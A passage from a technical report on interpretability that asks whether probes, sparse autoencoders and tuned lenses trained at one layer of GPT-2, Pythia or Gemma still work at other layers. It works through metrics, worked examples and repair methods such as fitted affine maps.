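Deleting the whole residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, including which token it is reading, so almost any reconstruction does better. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, which accompanies a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, warns that scoring against this baseline inflates the SAEs' apparent quality. The baseline made more sense in its original use, on SAEs for the output of an MLP, where deletion removes only one layer's contribution.

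The raw increase in loss is easier to judge than a score of 0.9. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3. If deletion made it assign equal probability to all 50,257 tokens, the loss would be 10.8. A score of 0.9 would then correspond to a loss of 4.05, an increase of 0.75, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct token. When Bloom (2024) released the GPT-2 SAEs, one commenter pointed out that an increase of 0.3 is about the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Another replied that the comparison is loose, because the two model families use different tokenizers and their losses were measured on different texts.

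In the same discussion, a commenter found that the layer 1 SAE explained more of the variance than the layer 7 SAE (95% versus 86%) but gave a much higher loss (6.45 versus 4.38). On the scale above, a loss of 6.45 would still score 0.58, although the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from about 3.7% to 0.16%.

The cause was the length of the texts. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and the commenter had used longer ones. At 128 tokens, the commenter's results matched Bloom's, which gave a loss of 3.33 for layer 1. A test of a frozen SAE at another layer should therefore use passages no longer than those in training, because poor results on long texts could be mistaken for a failure to transfer between layers.

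Even the raw loss may hardly change when an SAE loses a rare feature, such as one that fires on a particular kind of harmful request, because the loss is averaged over tokens.

### Comparing the dictionaries directly

Mean maximum cosine similarity compares two SAEs using only their decoder weights, so it needs no activations. It is the highest cosine similarity between each decoder direction in one dictionary and any direction in the other, averaged over the first dictionary. It ignores encoders, thresholds and biases, so two SAEs with identical decoder directions score 1 even if they fire on different tokens.

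As with the cosine between two probes, the average has to be compared with chance and with retraining at the same layer. Among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs at the same layer with different random starts, and counted a latent as shared if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. In five models, 47 to 63% of latents were shared. If about half the latents at one layer also lack a match at the next, that alone is not evidence of basis drift.

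Cosines also miss most of the effects of one layer's latents on the next layer's. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layers 7 and 8 and on the output of layer 8's MLP. They looked for triples in which a layer 7 latent and an MLP latent together predict a layer 8 latent. To test each triple, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and checked whether the layer 8 latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

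Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 passed. In 88.0% of those, the layer 8 latent had a cosine below 0.7 with both of its partners. In a check on Gemma-3-4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, the share was 53.6%. In Pythia, triples whose MLP latent and layer 8 latent had a cosine of at least 0.7 still passed more often, at 70.2% compared with 14.5% overall.

These percentages mean that a table of cosines would be a poor guide to which layer 8 latents depend on which earlier ones. They count triples, and one latent can belong to many, so the share of layer 8 latents that lack a close match in layer 7's dictionary could differ from 88%.

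### Twelve autoencoders on Pythia-160M

Ghilardi and colleagues ran the main test of frozen SAE transfer in 2024 on a small model, Pythia-160M. They trained a JumpReLU SAE on the residual stream after each of the model's 12 layers, using a billion tokens per SAE. They then used every SAE to reconstruct the activations of every layer and calculated the cross-entropy loss score for all 144 combinations. Their matrix of scores has one column per SAE and one row per target layer, the reverse of this report's transfer matrix for probes.

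The SAEs partly worked on neighbouring layers, and did better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. The paper plots the matrix but does not quantify the decline with distance. In notes to its results, the paper singles out layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0), where each layer's SAE scored almost as well on the other layer as that layer's own SAE did. Transfer therefore depends on which two layers are involved as well as on the distance between them.

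Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that SAEs transfer only partially, and perhaps not reliably enough for downstream applications. They recommend fine-tuning an SAE on its new layer. In *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) instead trained one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers.

Their caution seems justified, and the problem may be even worse than the score indicates. On the GPT-2 scale above, a difference of 0.02 in the score corresponds to a difference of 0.15 in loss, which is as much as Bloom's layer 8 SAE adds to the loss when used at its own layer. One SAE could therefore damage the model's predictions twice as much as another with nearly the same score.

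### Differences between layers without any transfer

The better transfer to preceding layers could arise because earlier layers are easier to reconstruct. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small show the pattern when each runs at the layer it was trained on:

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 3.44 |
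| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 3.57 |

These SAEs read the residual stream as it enters each layer, so layer 0 here means the embedding. The Pythia SAEs read the stream as it leaves each layer, so mixing up the two conventions puts an SAE one layer off.

An SAE from layer 6 might score better on layer 5 than on layer 7 because layer 5 is easier. Comparing the layer 4 and layer 6 SAEs on layer 5 avoids this problem by keeping the target fixed. Each moved SAE can also be compared with the target layer's own SAE, just as a moved probe can be compared with a refitted one. If SAEs still transfer better to earlier layers than to later ones, a likely reason is that the later layer's residual stream still contains much of what earlier layers added. An SAE trained there may have latents for that information, while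 an SAE from the earlier layer was not trained on what the next layer adds.

Interpreting L0 also requires knowing the L0 of the target layer's own SAE. An L0 of 19 is normal for the layer 2 SAE, but at layer 8 it would be far below the 65 of that layer's own SAE.

The reason L0 rises with depth is less clear. Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient for all twelve SAEs and attributes the rise to the growing length of the residual stream. Squared error grows with the square of the length, while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to length, so with a fixed coefficient the penalty would have less effect at later layers. But *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reports that the training loss divided the squared error by the length of the centred activation. Both terms then grow in proportion to length, so the balance between them doesn't change. *GPT2 Small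 Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* also suggests that L0 may rise because later layers contain more features.

### One autoencoder on six layers of GPT-2 small

Dorrell repeated the frozen test in 2026 with Bloom's layer 8 SAE, which has 24,576 latents. The aim was to check whether mathematical conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet would fail on activations the SAE had not been trained for. On the same 65,024 tokens at every layer, the FVU was:

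| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 (source) | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

The SAE's reconstruction error roughly doubled one layer away from the source layer. Nearly all of that increase comes from changing layers, because the variance explained by Bloom's SAEs trained on layers 7, 8 and 9 differs by only about half a percentage point per layer. Two layers after the source, the SAE did worse than returning the mean activation for every token.

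The SAE did slightly better on the layer after its own (layer 9) than on the layer before (layer 7). Two layers away, it did much better on the earlier layer (layer 6) than on the later one (layer 10). This only partly fits the Pythia result, but the two tests used different models, types of SAE and measures.

Even at layer 8, Dorrell's FVU of 0.14 is about twice the 0.07 that Bloom's table implies for the same SAE. One likely cause is that Dorrell left out the first token of each passage, which has an extremely large activation that would raise the total variance and lower the FVU. So an FVU from one paper is a poor baseline for a transfer test in another.

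Some latents began to fire on nearly every token. One fired on 1 to 3% of tokens at layer 8 and on 84 to 99% at layer 10, depending on the position in the passage. Another fired on 6 to 38% of the first 40 tokens at layer 8 and on all of them at layer 6. A third fired on 9 to 22% of tokens after position 40 at layer 8 and on 99 to 100% of them at layer 4. This would happen if a shift in the residual stream raised a latent's encoder value above its threshold, whether or not the latent's direction still fit the new layer.

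These three latents are extreme cases. Dorrell found them by searching for pairs in which one latent fires only when the other does, a relation that an optimal dictionary should not contain. There were 146 such pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and three at layer 10, but none at layers 7 and 9. An SAE can therefore have no such pairs and still have twice its original error.

The failure at layer 10 may be concentrated in a few directions. Dorrell reports that the standard deviation of the error rose from about 3 to 66, apparently along the direction where the error is largest. If so, removing that direction and recomputing the FVU would show whether the SAE still reconstructs the rest of the activation.

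Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small are both tiny by current standards, and no comparable test on a larger model appears to have been published. The results may not scale in a simple way. Each layer of a deeper model contributes a smaller part of the residual stream, which could make neighbouring layers more alike, but directions can also change over more layers.

### Encoder failure and decoder failure

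An SAE applied at another layer can fail because its decoder directions no longer match the features, or because its encoder no longer activates the right latents. These failures need different fixes, and measuring FVU alone is not enough to distinguish them.

A feature's direction can change between the source and target layers. If the old and new directions have cosine similarity c and the feature is present with strength a, the best reconstruction along the old decoder direction has length ac. This leaves a squared error of a²(1 − c²), compared with a² without any reconstruction. A latent that keeps the old direction can therefore explain at most c² of the feature's squared norm, which is 81% at a cosine of 0.9, 49% at 0.7 and 25% at 0.5.

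The encoder may achieve less than this limit. Let the strength be 1, and let the latent have a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8 and the same direction in its encoder and decoder. At the source layer the encoder value is 1, so the latent fires and reconstructs the feature exactly. The results after a turn are:

| Cosine between old and new directions | Encoder value | Does the latent fire? | Share explained | Most the decoder direction could explain |
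|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 81% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | No | 0% | 49% |

The loss is abrupt, with the SAE explaining about 64% of the feature just above a cosine of 0.8 and none of it just below. The latent would still fire at a lower cosine if the turned feature were strong enough. For example, a cosine of 0.7 and a strength of 1.5 give an encoder value of 1.05, which is enough to make it fire. Someone studying only the latent's strongest examples might therefore conclude that it transfers well.

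The c² limit applies to a single latent, and other latents may be able to reconstruct what it misses. In two dimensions, if a feature turns from (1, 0) to about (0.7, 0.71), a latent with direction (1, 0) can capture only about half of the feature's squared length. If the dictionary also has a latent with direction (0, 1), the two together can reconstruct the feature perfectly. But two latents then represent one feature, so L0 rises and neither latent keeps its old meaning.

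### Keeping the decoder and solving for new codes

To measure how much of the failure is due to the encoder, one can keep the old decoder and choose the latents' strengths afresh for each activation at the target layer. The best strengths z minimise

‖h − b − W_dec z‖²

with no negative entries and at most k latents active. Setting k to the L0 of the target layer's own SAE keeps the comparison fair, since more active latents nearly always reduce the error. Using the target layer's mean for b prevents a shift in the stream from counting against the decoder directions.

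Finding the exact minimum is impractical with thousands of latents, but matching pursuit approximates it. It picks the latent that reduces the error most, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until k latents are active.

The target layer's own decoder needs the same treatment. Dorrell notes that sparse coding algorithms can close the gap between a standard encoder's codes and the best ones, so solving for new codes may improve an SAE even at the layer where it was trained. With invented numbers, the FVUs at the target layer might be:

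| Decoder | With the SAE's own encoder | With newly solved codes |
|---|---|---|
| Moved SAE | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Target layer's own SAE | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The transferred SAE does 0.18 worse than the SAE trained at the target layer. Solving for new codes while keeping the transferred decoder directions reduces the gap to 0.05, so those directions account for 0.05 of the loss. The other 0.13 comes from the encoder, its thresholds and the offsets, so correcting those would be the first repair to try.

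A low error with new codes could also come from the size of the dictionary. With 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, some combination will fit many activations fairly well whatever the directions are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts such as the decoder frozen instead of trained, as a random baseline. The best baseline scored within 10% of fully trained SAEs on the reported measures. The old decoder's low error is therefore evidence that its directions persist at the new layer only if it beats a random dictionary with the same size, k and method of solving for codes.

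Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents keep their meanings, because the solver may combine them in new ways. Comparing each latent's activations on the same tokens at the source and target layers tests this directly. A latent that has kept its meaning should be active on mostly the same tokens at both layers, and its activation strengths should be correlated.

The reverse test keeps the encoder and fits a new decoder to the target activations by linear regression. If the new decoder reconstructs those activations much better than the old one, the latents still fire on useful patterns, but the old decoder's vectors for them have the wrong directions or lengths.

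Neither Ghilardi and colleagues nor Dorrell ran either test. The latents that fire almost everywhere in GPT-2 suggest some encoder failure, but without solving for new codes, we can't tell how much of the FVU of 1.38 at layer 10 this failure explains.

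## What the loss of performance with distance shows about basis drift

A frozen probe or SAE usually does worse the further it is from its source layer. A steep decline doesn't necessarily mean rapid basis drift, in which the model's directions change quickly from layer to layer. Performance relative to a refitted probe also falls when later layers add new information or when the noise around an old direction changes, and both can happen without the old direction moving.

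### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The best-known tool that researchers move across layers is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To predict the next token, a model normalises its final residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer:

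logits = LayerNorm(h(l)) W_U

Each column of W_U works like a linear probe for one possible next token, so the lens applies 50,000 or more last-layer probes to an earlier layer at once.

Belrose and colleagues report that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails for several other open models. At more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the current input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was consistently biased toward some tokens. Its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

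When the lens fails, the model may not have worked out its prediction yet, or it may hold the prediction in different directions. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct for the second possibility. It adds a learned matrix A and offset b for each layer, together called a translator:

logits = LayerNorm(A h(l) + b) W_U

The offset makes up for what later layers add on average, and the matrix can rotate or stretch the activation. Training adjusts only the translator, to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in all the models tested.

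The tuned lens's predictions were still worse at early layers than at late ones, so some of the logit lens's failure at early layers probably reflects missing information. The part that the translator recovers could be basis drift, but a matrix with millions of weights can also learn to make predictions that the model hasn't made yet. For example, it could map "New" at an early layer to "York" even if the model makes that connection only later. Belrose and colleagues found that directions with more influence on the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia-410M also tended to have more influence on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). The lens therefore seems to rely on features that the model uses, but this doesn't show when the model would have made the connection itself.

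In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tried to rule out basis drift with a simpler translator. Nadaf steered six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, by adding the difference between average activations with and without worked examples. There was sometimes a gap between the two methods, where steering succeeded but the logit lens could not decode the answer at any layer. Translators closed only one of 14 such gaps, and Nadaf concluded that differences in representation between layers don't explain them. However, these translators used diagonal matrices, which can rescale each coordinate but cannot correct for a rotation, or even for two coordinates changing places. A small neural network trained as a probe closed five of ten gaps, so at least some of the information was present in the activations.

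### Transfer penalties in Pythia-12B

Belrose and colleagues also applied each layer's tuned lens, unchanged, to every other layer of Pythia-12B. The transfer penalties (a lens's loss at the new layer minus its loss at its source layer) were low overall, especially between nearby layers. To find out what predicts them, Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Their similarity measure, the Frobenius cosine, treats each matrix as one long list of numbers:

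S = ⟨C₁, C₂⟩ / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖)

where ⟨C₁, C₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Once they removed the two outlier dimensions that appear at about layer 4, similarity declined smoothly with the distance between layers. Transfer penalties were higher where similarity was lower, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.78.

This correlation is weaker evidence for basis drift than it seems, because both quantities change with the distance between layers and would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing only pairs of layers that are the same distance apart would test whether covariance predicts anything that distance doesn't.

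Comparing covariances can also miss a change of basis or falsely indicate one. If all coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, any rotation leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, even though every feature has moved. A layer that adds a large new signal in one direction changes the covariance without moving any of the old features.

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) repeated the covariance comparison in three weather-forecasting models. They trained a translator from each intermediate state to the final one and found that covariances at different depths became much more similar after translation. They take this to mean that most of the drift is a change of basis.

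But their translators minimise squared error against the final state, which tends to make covariances similar anyway. Suppose the final state has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, and an early layer contains only the first. The best translator reproduces the first feature and leaves the second at zero, so the translated variances are 4 and 0. The Frobenius cosine is 16/(4 × √17), or 0.97, although one of the two features is missing. Forecast error fell with nearly every block of layers even after translation, which shows that the models were adding information.

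### Predicting features several layers ahead

A more direct way to find out how much of a later activation is new is to predict it from an earlier one. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, did this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. They used ridge regression to fit a matrix T and an offset b that predict the residual stream k layers later at the same token:

ĥ(l+k) = T h(l) + b

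They then took SAE latents from the later layer and computed the dot product of each latent's decoder direction d with the predicted activation ĥ and with the true activation h. The score is R², the share of the variation in d·h that d·ĥ explains.

A fitted map can undo any rotation between the two layers, so basis drift alone would not lower R². A low R² means the feature depends on something else, such as a nonlinear computation or information from other tokens. The test therefore complements frozen transfer. If a frozen probe fails at a distance where R² is high for the same property, the information was probably carried forward in a changed form. If R² is also low, the later layer may have newly computed it.

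Many latents had an R² above 0.95 when the target was layer 10 and the source was one or four layers earlier. This number fell with distance, and it was lower in later layers even at short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers overwrite more.

The decline reversed in the deep layers. For latents at layer 21, average R² was lowest when the source was ten layers earlier, then rose as the source moved further back. Szablewski and Masiak do not explain this rise. It may occur because some late latents respond to particular words. Li and Subramani found that linear probes identify words best in early layers, so a linear map from layer 2 could predict such latents better than one from layer 11. The rise could also come from how Szablewski and Masiak selected latents. They excluded those with an R² below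 −1, and if they did so separately for each distance, the averages for long distances would omit the worst-predicted latents.

Their R² also covers only tokens on which the latent was active, so it measures how well the map predicts the latent's strength, but not how well it predicts when the latent fires.

Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in this linear transport. For each pair of layers, they computed canonical correlations ρᵢ, which measure how well the best-matched directions at the two layers predict each other, and combined them as

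d_eff = (Σρᵢ²)² / Σρᵢ⁴

For layer 10, d_eff was 2,198 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions at a distance of one layer, 1,453 at seven and 1,291 at ten. But d_eff measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are, so it would still be 2,304 if every ρᵢ² were only 0.1.

Replacing the residual stream with its linear prediction did little damage over short distances. At five of 256 token positions, for distances below five layers, it did less than 1.2% of the damage that zeroing the stream did. At ten layers, it did 7.1%. *ReSAE* (2026) uses a similar map to train SAEs on the part of each activation that an earlier layer does not predict.

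### Why a refitted probe can turn when the concept has not

Even if the refitted probe points in a new direction, the model may still represent the concept as before. Let Δμ be the difference between the class means at the target layer, and Σ the covariance of the activations within each class. A frozen probe w separates the classes by

d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

standard deviations. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

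w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ

and separates them by √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ). Its direction depends on Σ as well as on Δμ, so a change in the noise is enough to turn it.

Suppose Δμ is (2, 0) at both layers. At the source layer, the two coordinates have independent noise with a variance of 1, so the best probe is (1, 0), with a d′ of 2 and an AUC of 92.1%. At the target layer, each coordinate's noise still has a variance of 1, but the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.9. The best probe there uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Its weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from the source probe, and it has a d′ of 4.59 and an AUC of 99.9%.

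The frozen probe still has an AUC of 92.1%, the same as at its source layer, but it captures only 44% of the separation now available. The concept's mean difference has not moved, so it would be a mistake to infer basis drift from the 42-degree turn and this lower share.

The share of d′ that the frozen probe keeps (its d′ divided by the refitted probe's) equals the correlation between the two probes' scores within a class, because Δμ = Σw*. The formula is the one given earlier for the preference probes, with Σ as the within-class covariance. In this example the share is 0.44, well below the cosine of 0.74 between the weight vectors.

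One can test whether the noise explains a turn by computing Σ⁻¹Δμ from the source layer's Δμ and the target layer's Σ, then using the result as a probe at the target. If this probe does as well as the refitted one, the class difference has kept its useful direction and the noise has changed. In the example, the two probes would match exactly. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, Σ needs regularisation, and the refitted probe should use the same amount of it.

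### Measuring the turn directly

Class-mean differences avoid the problem of correlated noise, but their direction can change even when the original signal has not rotated. Suppose Δμ is (1, 0) at one layer and the next layers add (0, 3), giving (1, 3). The two differences have a cosine of 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees, although the original (1, 0) component is unchanged. With equal noise, a frozen probe would separate the classes as well as before, while a refitted one would separate them about three times as well.

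*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's main direction before and after the band of layers in which the model assembles the concept. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% were below 0.5. Because the model is still building the concept in these layers, new signal could account for much of the change. The early direction may also be poorly estimated if the classes are barely separated there. The result is a good reason not to reuse a probe from the start of such a band, but it doesn't show that an existing representation has rotated.

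*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides better evidence of rotation, from five 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 small. Oskin used ordinary text to fit one rotation for each step between layers, then tested whether it carried a set of concept directions from one layer to the next. The fitting used no information about the concepts. The rotations explained 93% of the variation in the concept directions, compared with 76% if the directions were assumed not to move. The average turn was about 29 degrees per layer, and the same rotations worked nearly as well on different text.

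The same models also added much new content. Across layers 8 to 11, where the final prediction forms, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the stream grew 1.74 times longer, whereas a rotation preserves length. Even between layers 1 and 6, 81% of the resulting state was new. A frozen probe in these models could therefore perform worse than a refitted one both because concept directions rotate and because later layers add information.

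The kind of change may also depend on depth. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits a linear map for each layer into a rotation and a shear, the part that alters lengths and angles. In two models, rotation accounted for most of what the maps explained, but the first layer's shear was three to five times as large as any later layer's. Probes and autoencoders may therefore fail to transfer out of the first layer for reasons that mostly don't apply to the rest of the network.

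The right rotation should undo a pure change of basis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) appears to show this for SAEs, though across models trained from different random seeds, not across layers. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed the other models' activations less accurately than using the mean activation would. After a single fitted rotation, the variance it explained came within 0.025 of the SAE's own baseline.

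However, the same SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Much of the recovery could therefore come from matching the covariance, even if individual features don't line up. A layer-to-layer version of the test should also check that each latent fires on the same tokens after the rotation.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety and found that distillation rotated them about as much as the safety direction. A probe's AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the original dataset, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. Similar controls across layers could show whether a rotation is specific to one concept or part of a general change in the residual stream.

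The angle also needs an error estimate. Yang and colleagues randomly reassigned their true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed the largest drop in cosine between early and late layers. Shuffling the labels removes the truth signal, so it shows what angles noise alone would produce. Resampling the examples with their labels intact would estimate the uncertainty in a real direction's angle.

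### Estimating a decay length

A decay length summarises how quickly transfer falls with distance. If the normalised score N is 1 at the source and falls by the same proportion at each layer, then after k layers

N = exp(−k/λ), so λ = −k / ln N

where λ is the decay length, the distance at which N falls to 37%. A score of 0.67 after four layers gives λ = 4/0.40, or about 10 layers. With an error of 0.05 either way in the score, λ could be anywhere from 8.4 to 12.2.

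If each layer turned a direction by the same angle but always towards a new, unrelated direction, the cosines would multiply, giving exponential decay. Oskin's 29 degrees per layer would leave a cosine of 0.87 after one layer and 0.59 after four, for a decay length of about 7.5 layers. But if every turn were in the same plane, the angles would add up to 116 degrees after four layers and the cosine would be −0.44, so the same rate of turning can produce either a gradual decline or a reversal of sign.

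The decay length also depends on the measure. In the earlier example, a 60-degree rotation halved the separation, but the AUC-based N was still about 0.85. If that rotation had occurred over four layers, the decay length would be about 24 layers using N and about 6 using the share of separation. Decay lengths are therefore comparable only when they use the same measure and, preferably, the same signal strength at the source.

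Scores at a single distance can't show whether the decay is exponential. Straight-line decay through the same 0.67 would reach zero after about 12 layers, where exponential decay still gives 0.30. Taking logarithms of the whole curve doesn't work well, because the logarithms of scores near zero are very noisy and negative scores have none. Fitting the exponential directly to the scores avoids the logarithms, but a persistent negative score still doesn't fit the model.

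Averaging over layers can also produce a smooth curve from a matrix with no gradual decay. Suppose ten layers form two blocks of five, with N = 1 within each block and N = 0 between them. The average scores by distance are:

| Distance in layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average N | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0 |

No individual cell has any of the intermediate values. The estimate of λ would be 8.5 layers at a distance of one and 3.6 at a distance of four, and a user could not tell from either estimate that transfer fails completely between layers 5 and 6.

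The Sudoku matrix of Kniazev and Fijalkow and the preference matrix of Gilg and colleagues both have blocks of this kind, so a single decay length would describe them badly. It might be a fair summary for the jailbreak probes of Kirch and colleagues, whose accuracy fell smoothly with distance. Deciding whether a single decay length is adequate requires the full matrix. Plotting N between each layer and the next shows where the breaks are and can suggest which layers to group when training a shared SAE.

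### Why transfer is easier in one direction

If a class difference turns by an angle θ, with equal noise in all directions and no other change, a frozen probe keeps the share cos θ whether it moves forward or backward. A strong asymmetry therefore suggests that something other than a turn has happened. The reported asymmetries also differ in direction:

| Tool and model | Better direction | Measure |
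|---|---|---|
| Tuned lenses, Pythia-12B | Forward, across the layer where outlier dimensions appear | Rise in loss from the source layer |
| Jailbreak probes, several models | Forward | Accuracy |
| SAEs, Pythia-160M | Backward | Cross-entropy loss score |
| One SAE, GPT-2 small | Forward by a little at one layer, backward by a lot at two | FVU |
| Preference probes, Gemma-3-27B | Neither, since transfer between the early and late blocks is poor both ways | Correlation |

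Much of this disagreement could arise because some target layers are easier than others. In Kirch and colleagues' models, accuracy generally rose with depth, which favours deeper targets, whereas earlier layers tend to be easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Neither result shows that directions last for more layers one way through the model than the other.

The transfer penalty has a similar bias because predictions are worse at early layers whichever lens is used. Subtracting the loss of the target layer's own lens would remove this bias.

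Belrose and colleagues link the asymmetry to the outlier dimensions, and they may still be right. A lens trained with those dimensions present can come to depend on their large values, which are missing at earlier layers. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the change occurs where the outliers appear. One could measure how much of the asymmetry the outliers cause by removing them, retraining the lenses and correcting the penalty for the target layer's own loss.

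*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) gives some support to the other explanation suggested for SAEs, that later layers still hold much of what earlier ones wrote. It measures whether texts that are close together at one layer are also close together at another. In DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, late layers predicted early ones much better than early layers predicted late ones. But an SAE transfers only if the directions it learned also remain usable at the later layer. The measure can't test this because it uses only distances between activations, which don't change if the whole residual stream rotates.

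Changes in noise can produce an asymmetry in either direction, depending on the score. In the correlated-noise example, the probe moved forward has a higher AUC than the target layer's probe moved back (92.1% against 85.3%), but it keeps only 44% of the separation available at its new layer, while the backward probe keeps 74%. The AUC-based N is about 0.84 in both directions. An asymmetry that appears under only one of these scores is poor evidence about how the model's representations change with depth.

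## Making a probe or autoencoder work at another layer

The easiest way to use a layer 10 probe is often to keep applying it at layer 10. A forward pass computes every layer anyway, so someone who needs only the probe's output gains nothing by moving it. Moving a probe or autoencoder is worthwhile when an experiment has to steer the target layer, when only that layer's activations were saved, or when an analysis compares layers. The methods below range from changing two numbers to retraining the model.

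### Resetting the offset and scale

If a frozen probe's AUC matches a refitted probe's, only its offset and scale need to change. Re-centring may be enough. With a few hundred labelled examples, one can also fit two numbers, α and β, that turn the frozen score s into a probability:

p = σ(αs + β)

A negative α means that the ranking has reversed, and the cause needs checking before anyone relies on the flipped probe.

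Setting an alarm threshold takes only negative examples. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on those examples at the target layer. With 200 negatives, the actual rate could be from 2% to 8%, while 2,000 negatives narrow that range to about 4% to 6%.

For an SAE, let μ be a layer's mean activation and r the typical distance of activations from it. One converts each target activation into the source layer's units, runs the SAE to get x̂, and converts the result back:

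x = (r_source / r_target)(h − μ_target) + μ_source

ĥ = (r_target / r_source)(x̂ − μ_source) + μ_target

In the earlier three-latent example, where the activation doubled to (6.4, 8.2), the correction first halves the activation, so only the correct latent fires and the reconstruction is (6.24, 8.32). It is better to compute r without outlier dimensions. Lawson and colleagues build a similar correction into training by standardising activations before the encoder and rescaling the decoder's output.

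One could also reset every latent's threshold so that it fires as often as it did at the source layer. This takes more data, since a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 fires only about 100 times in a million tokens. L0 will then be normal whether or not the transfer worked, so one should check that each latent still fires on mostly the same tokens as at the source layer.

### Fitting a map between the layers

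A rotated direction needs more than a new offset and scale. An affine map, which is a matrix A plus an offset c, can turn target activations into approximations of source activations:

h(l) ≈ A h(m) + c

Here l is the source layer and m is the target. The data are pairs of activations at the same token, one from each layer, and can be collected from any text without labels. *ReSAE* fits similar maps, from earlier layers to later ones, on 500,000 tokens. For Pythia-1.4B, each map has about 4.2 million weights.

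Running the old probe on the mapped activation gives

w·(A h + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

so the map turns the old probe into a new one with weights Aᵀw. If A comes from least squares or ridge regression, these are exactly the weights one would get by regressing the old probe's source-layer scores on the target activations. For a single probe, then, there is no need to fit the whole matrix. One can use the old probe's scores as labels and fit a new probe to them. The new probe learns to copy the old one, including its mistakes.

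An SAE also needs a map back to the target layer for its reconstruction. Inverting A is risky because regression shrinks directions it predicts badly, and the inverse magnifies errors along them. Fitting a second regression from source to target is usually safer.

The best results for such maps come from moving tools between models or between stages of training, not between layers. A rotation let an SAE reconstruct activations from models trained with other random seeds, and alignments fitted without labels transferred safety probes from one Qwen model to another. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested probes on a model during continued training and found that their performance fell close to chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map fitted on paired activations restored it in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery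 also required stretching or skewing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

Transferring a probe or autoencoder between layers may be harder than transferring it between two checkpoints of one model. The checkpoints can be compared at the same layer, whereas a later layer's activations also include whatever the layers in between have added. Lawson and colleagues came closer to testing transfer between layers in Pythia-70M, where they passed each layer's activations through its tuned-lens translator before training and testing single-layer SAEs. The translators made the SAEs worse at other layers. However, those translators are designed to predict the next token, so a map fitted to match activations might do better.

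The mapped probe or SAE should perform better on new texts than the frozen one. Comparing it with a probe refitted at the target layer, or with that layer's own SAE, shows how much it could still improve. It also helps to try a rotation before a full affine map, because the affine map may compute something the target layer doesn't represent in that form.

### Refitting the probe

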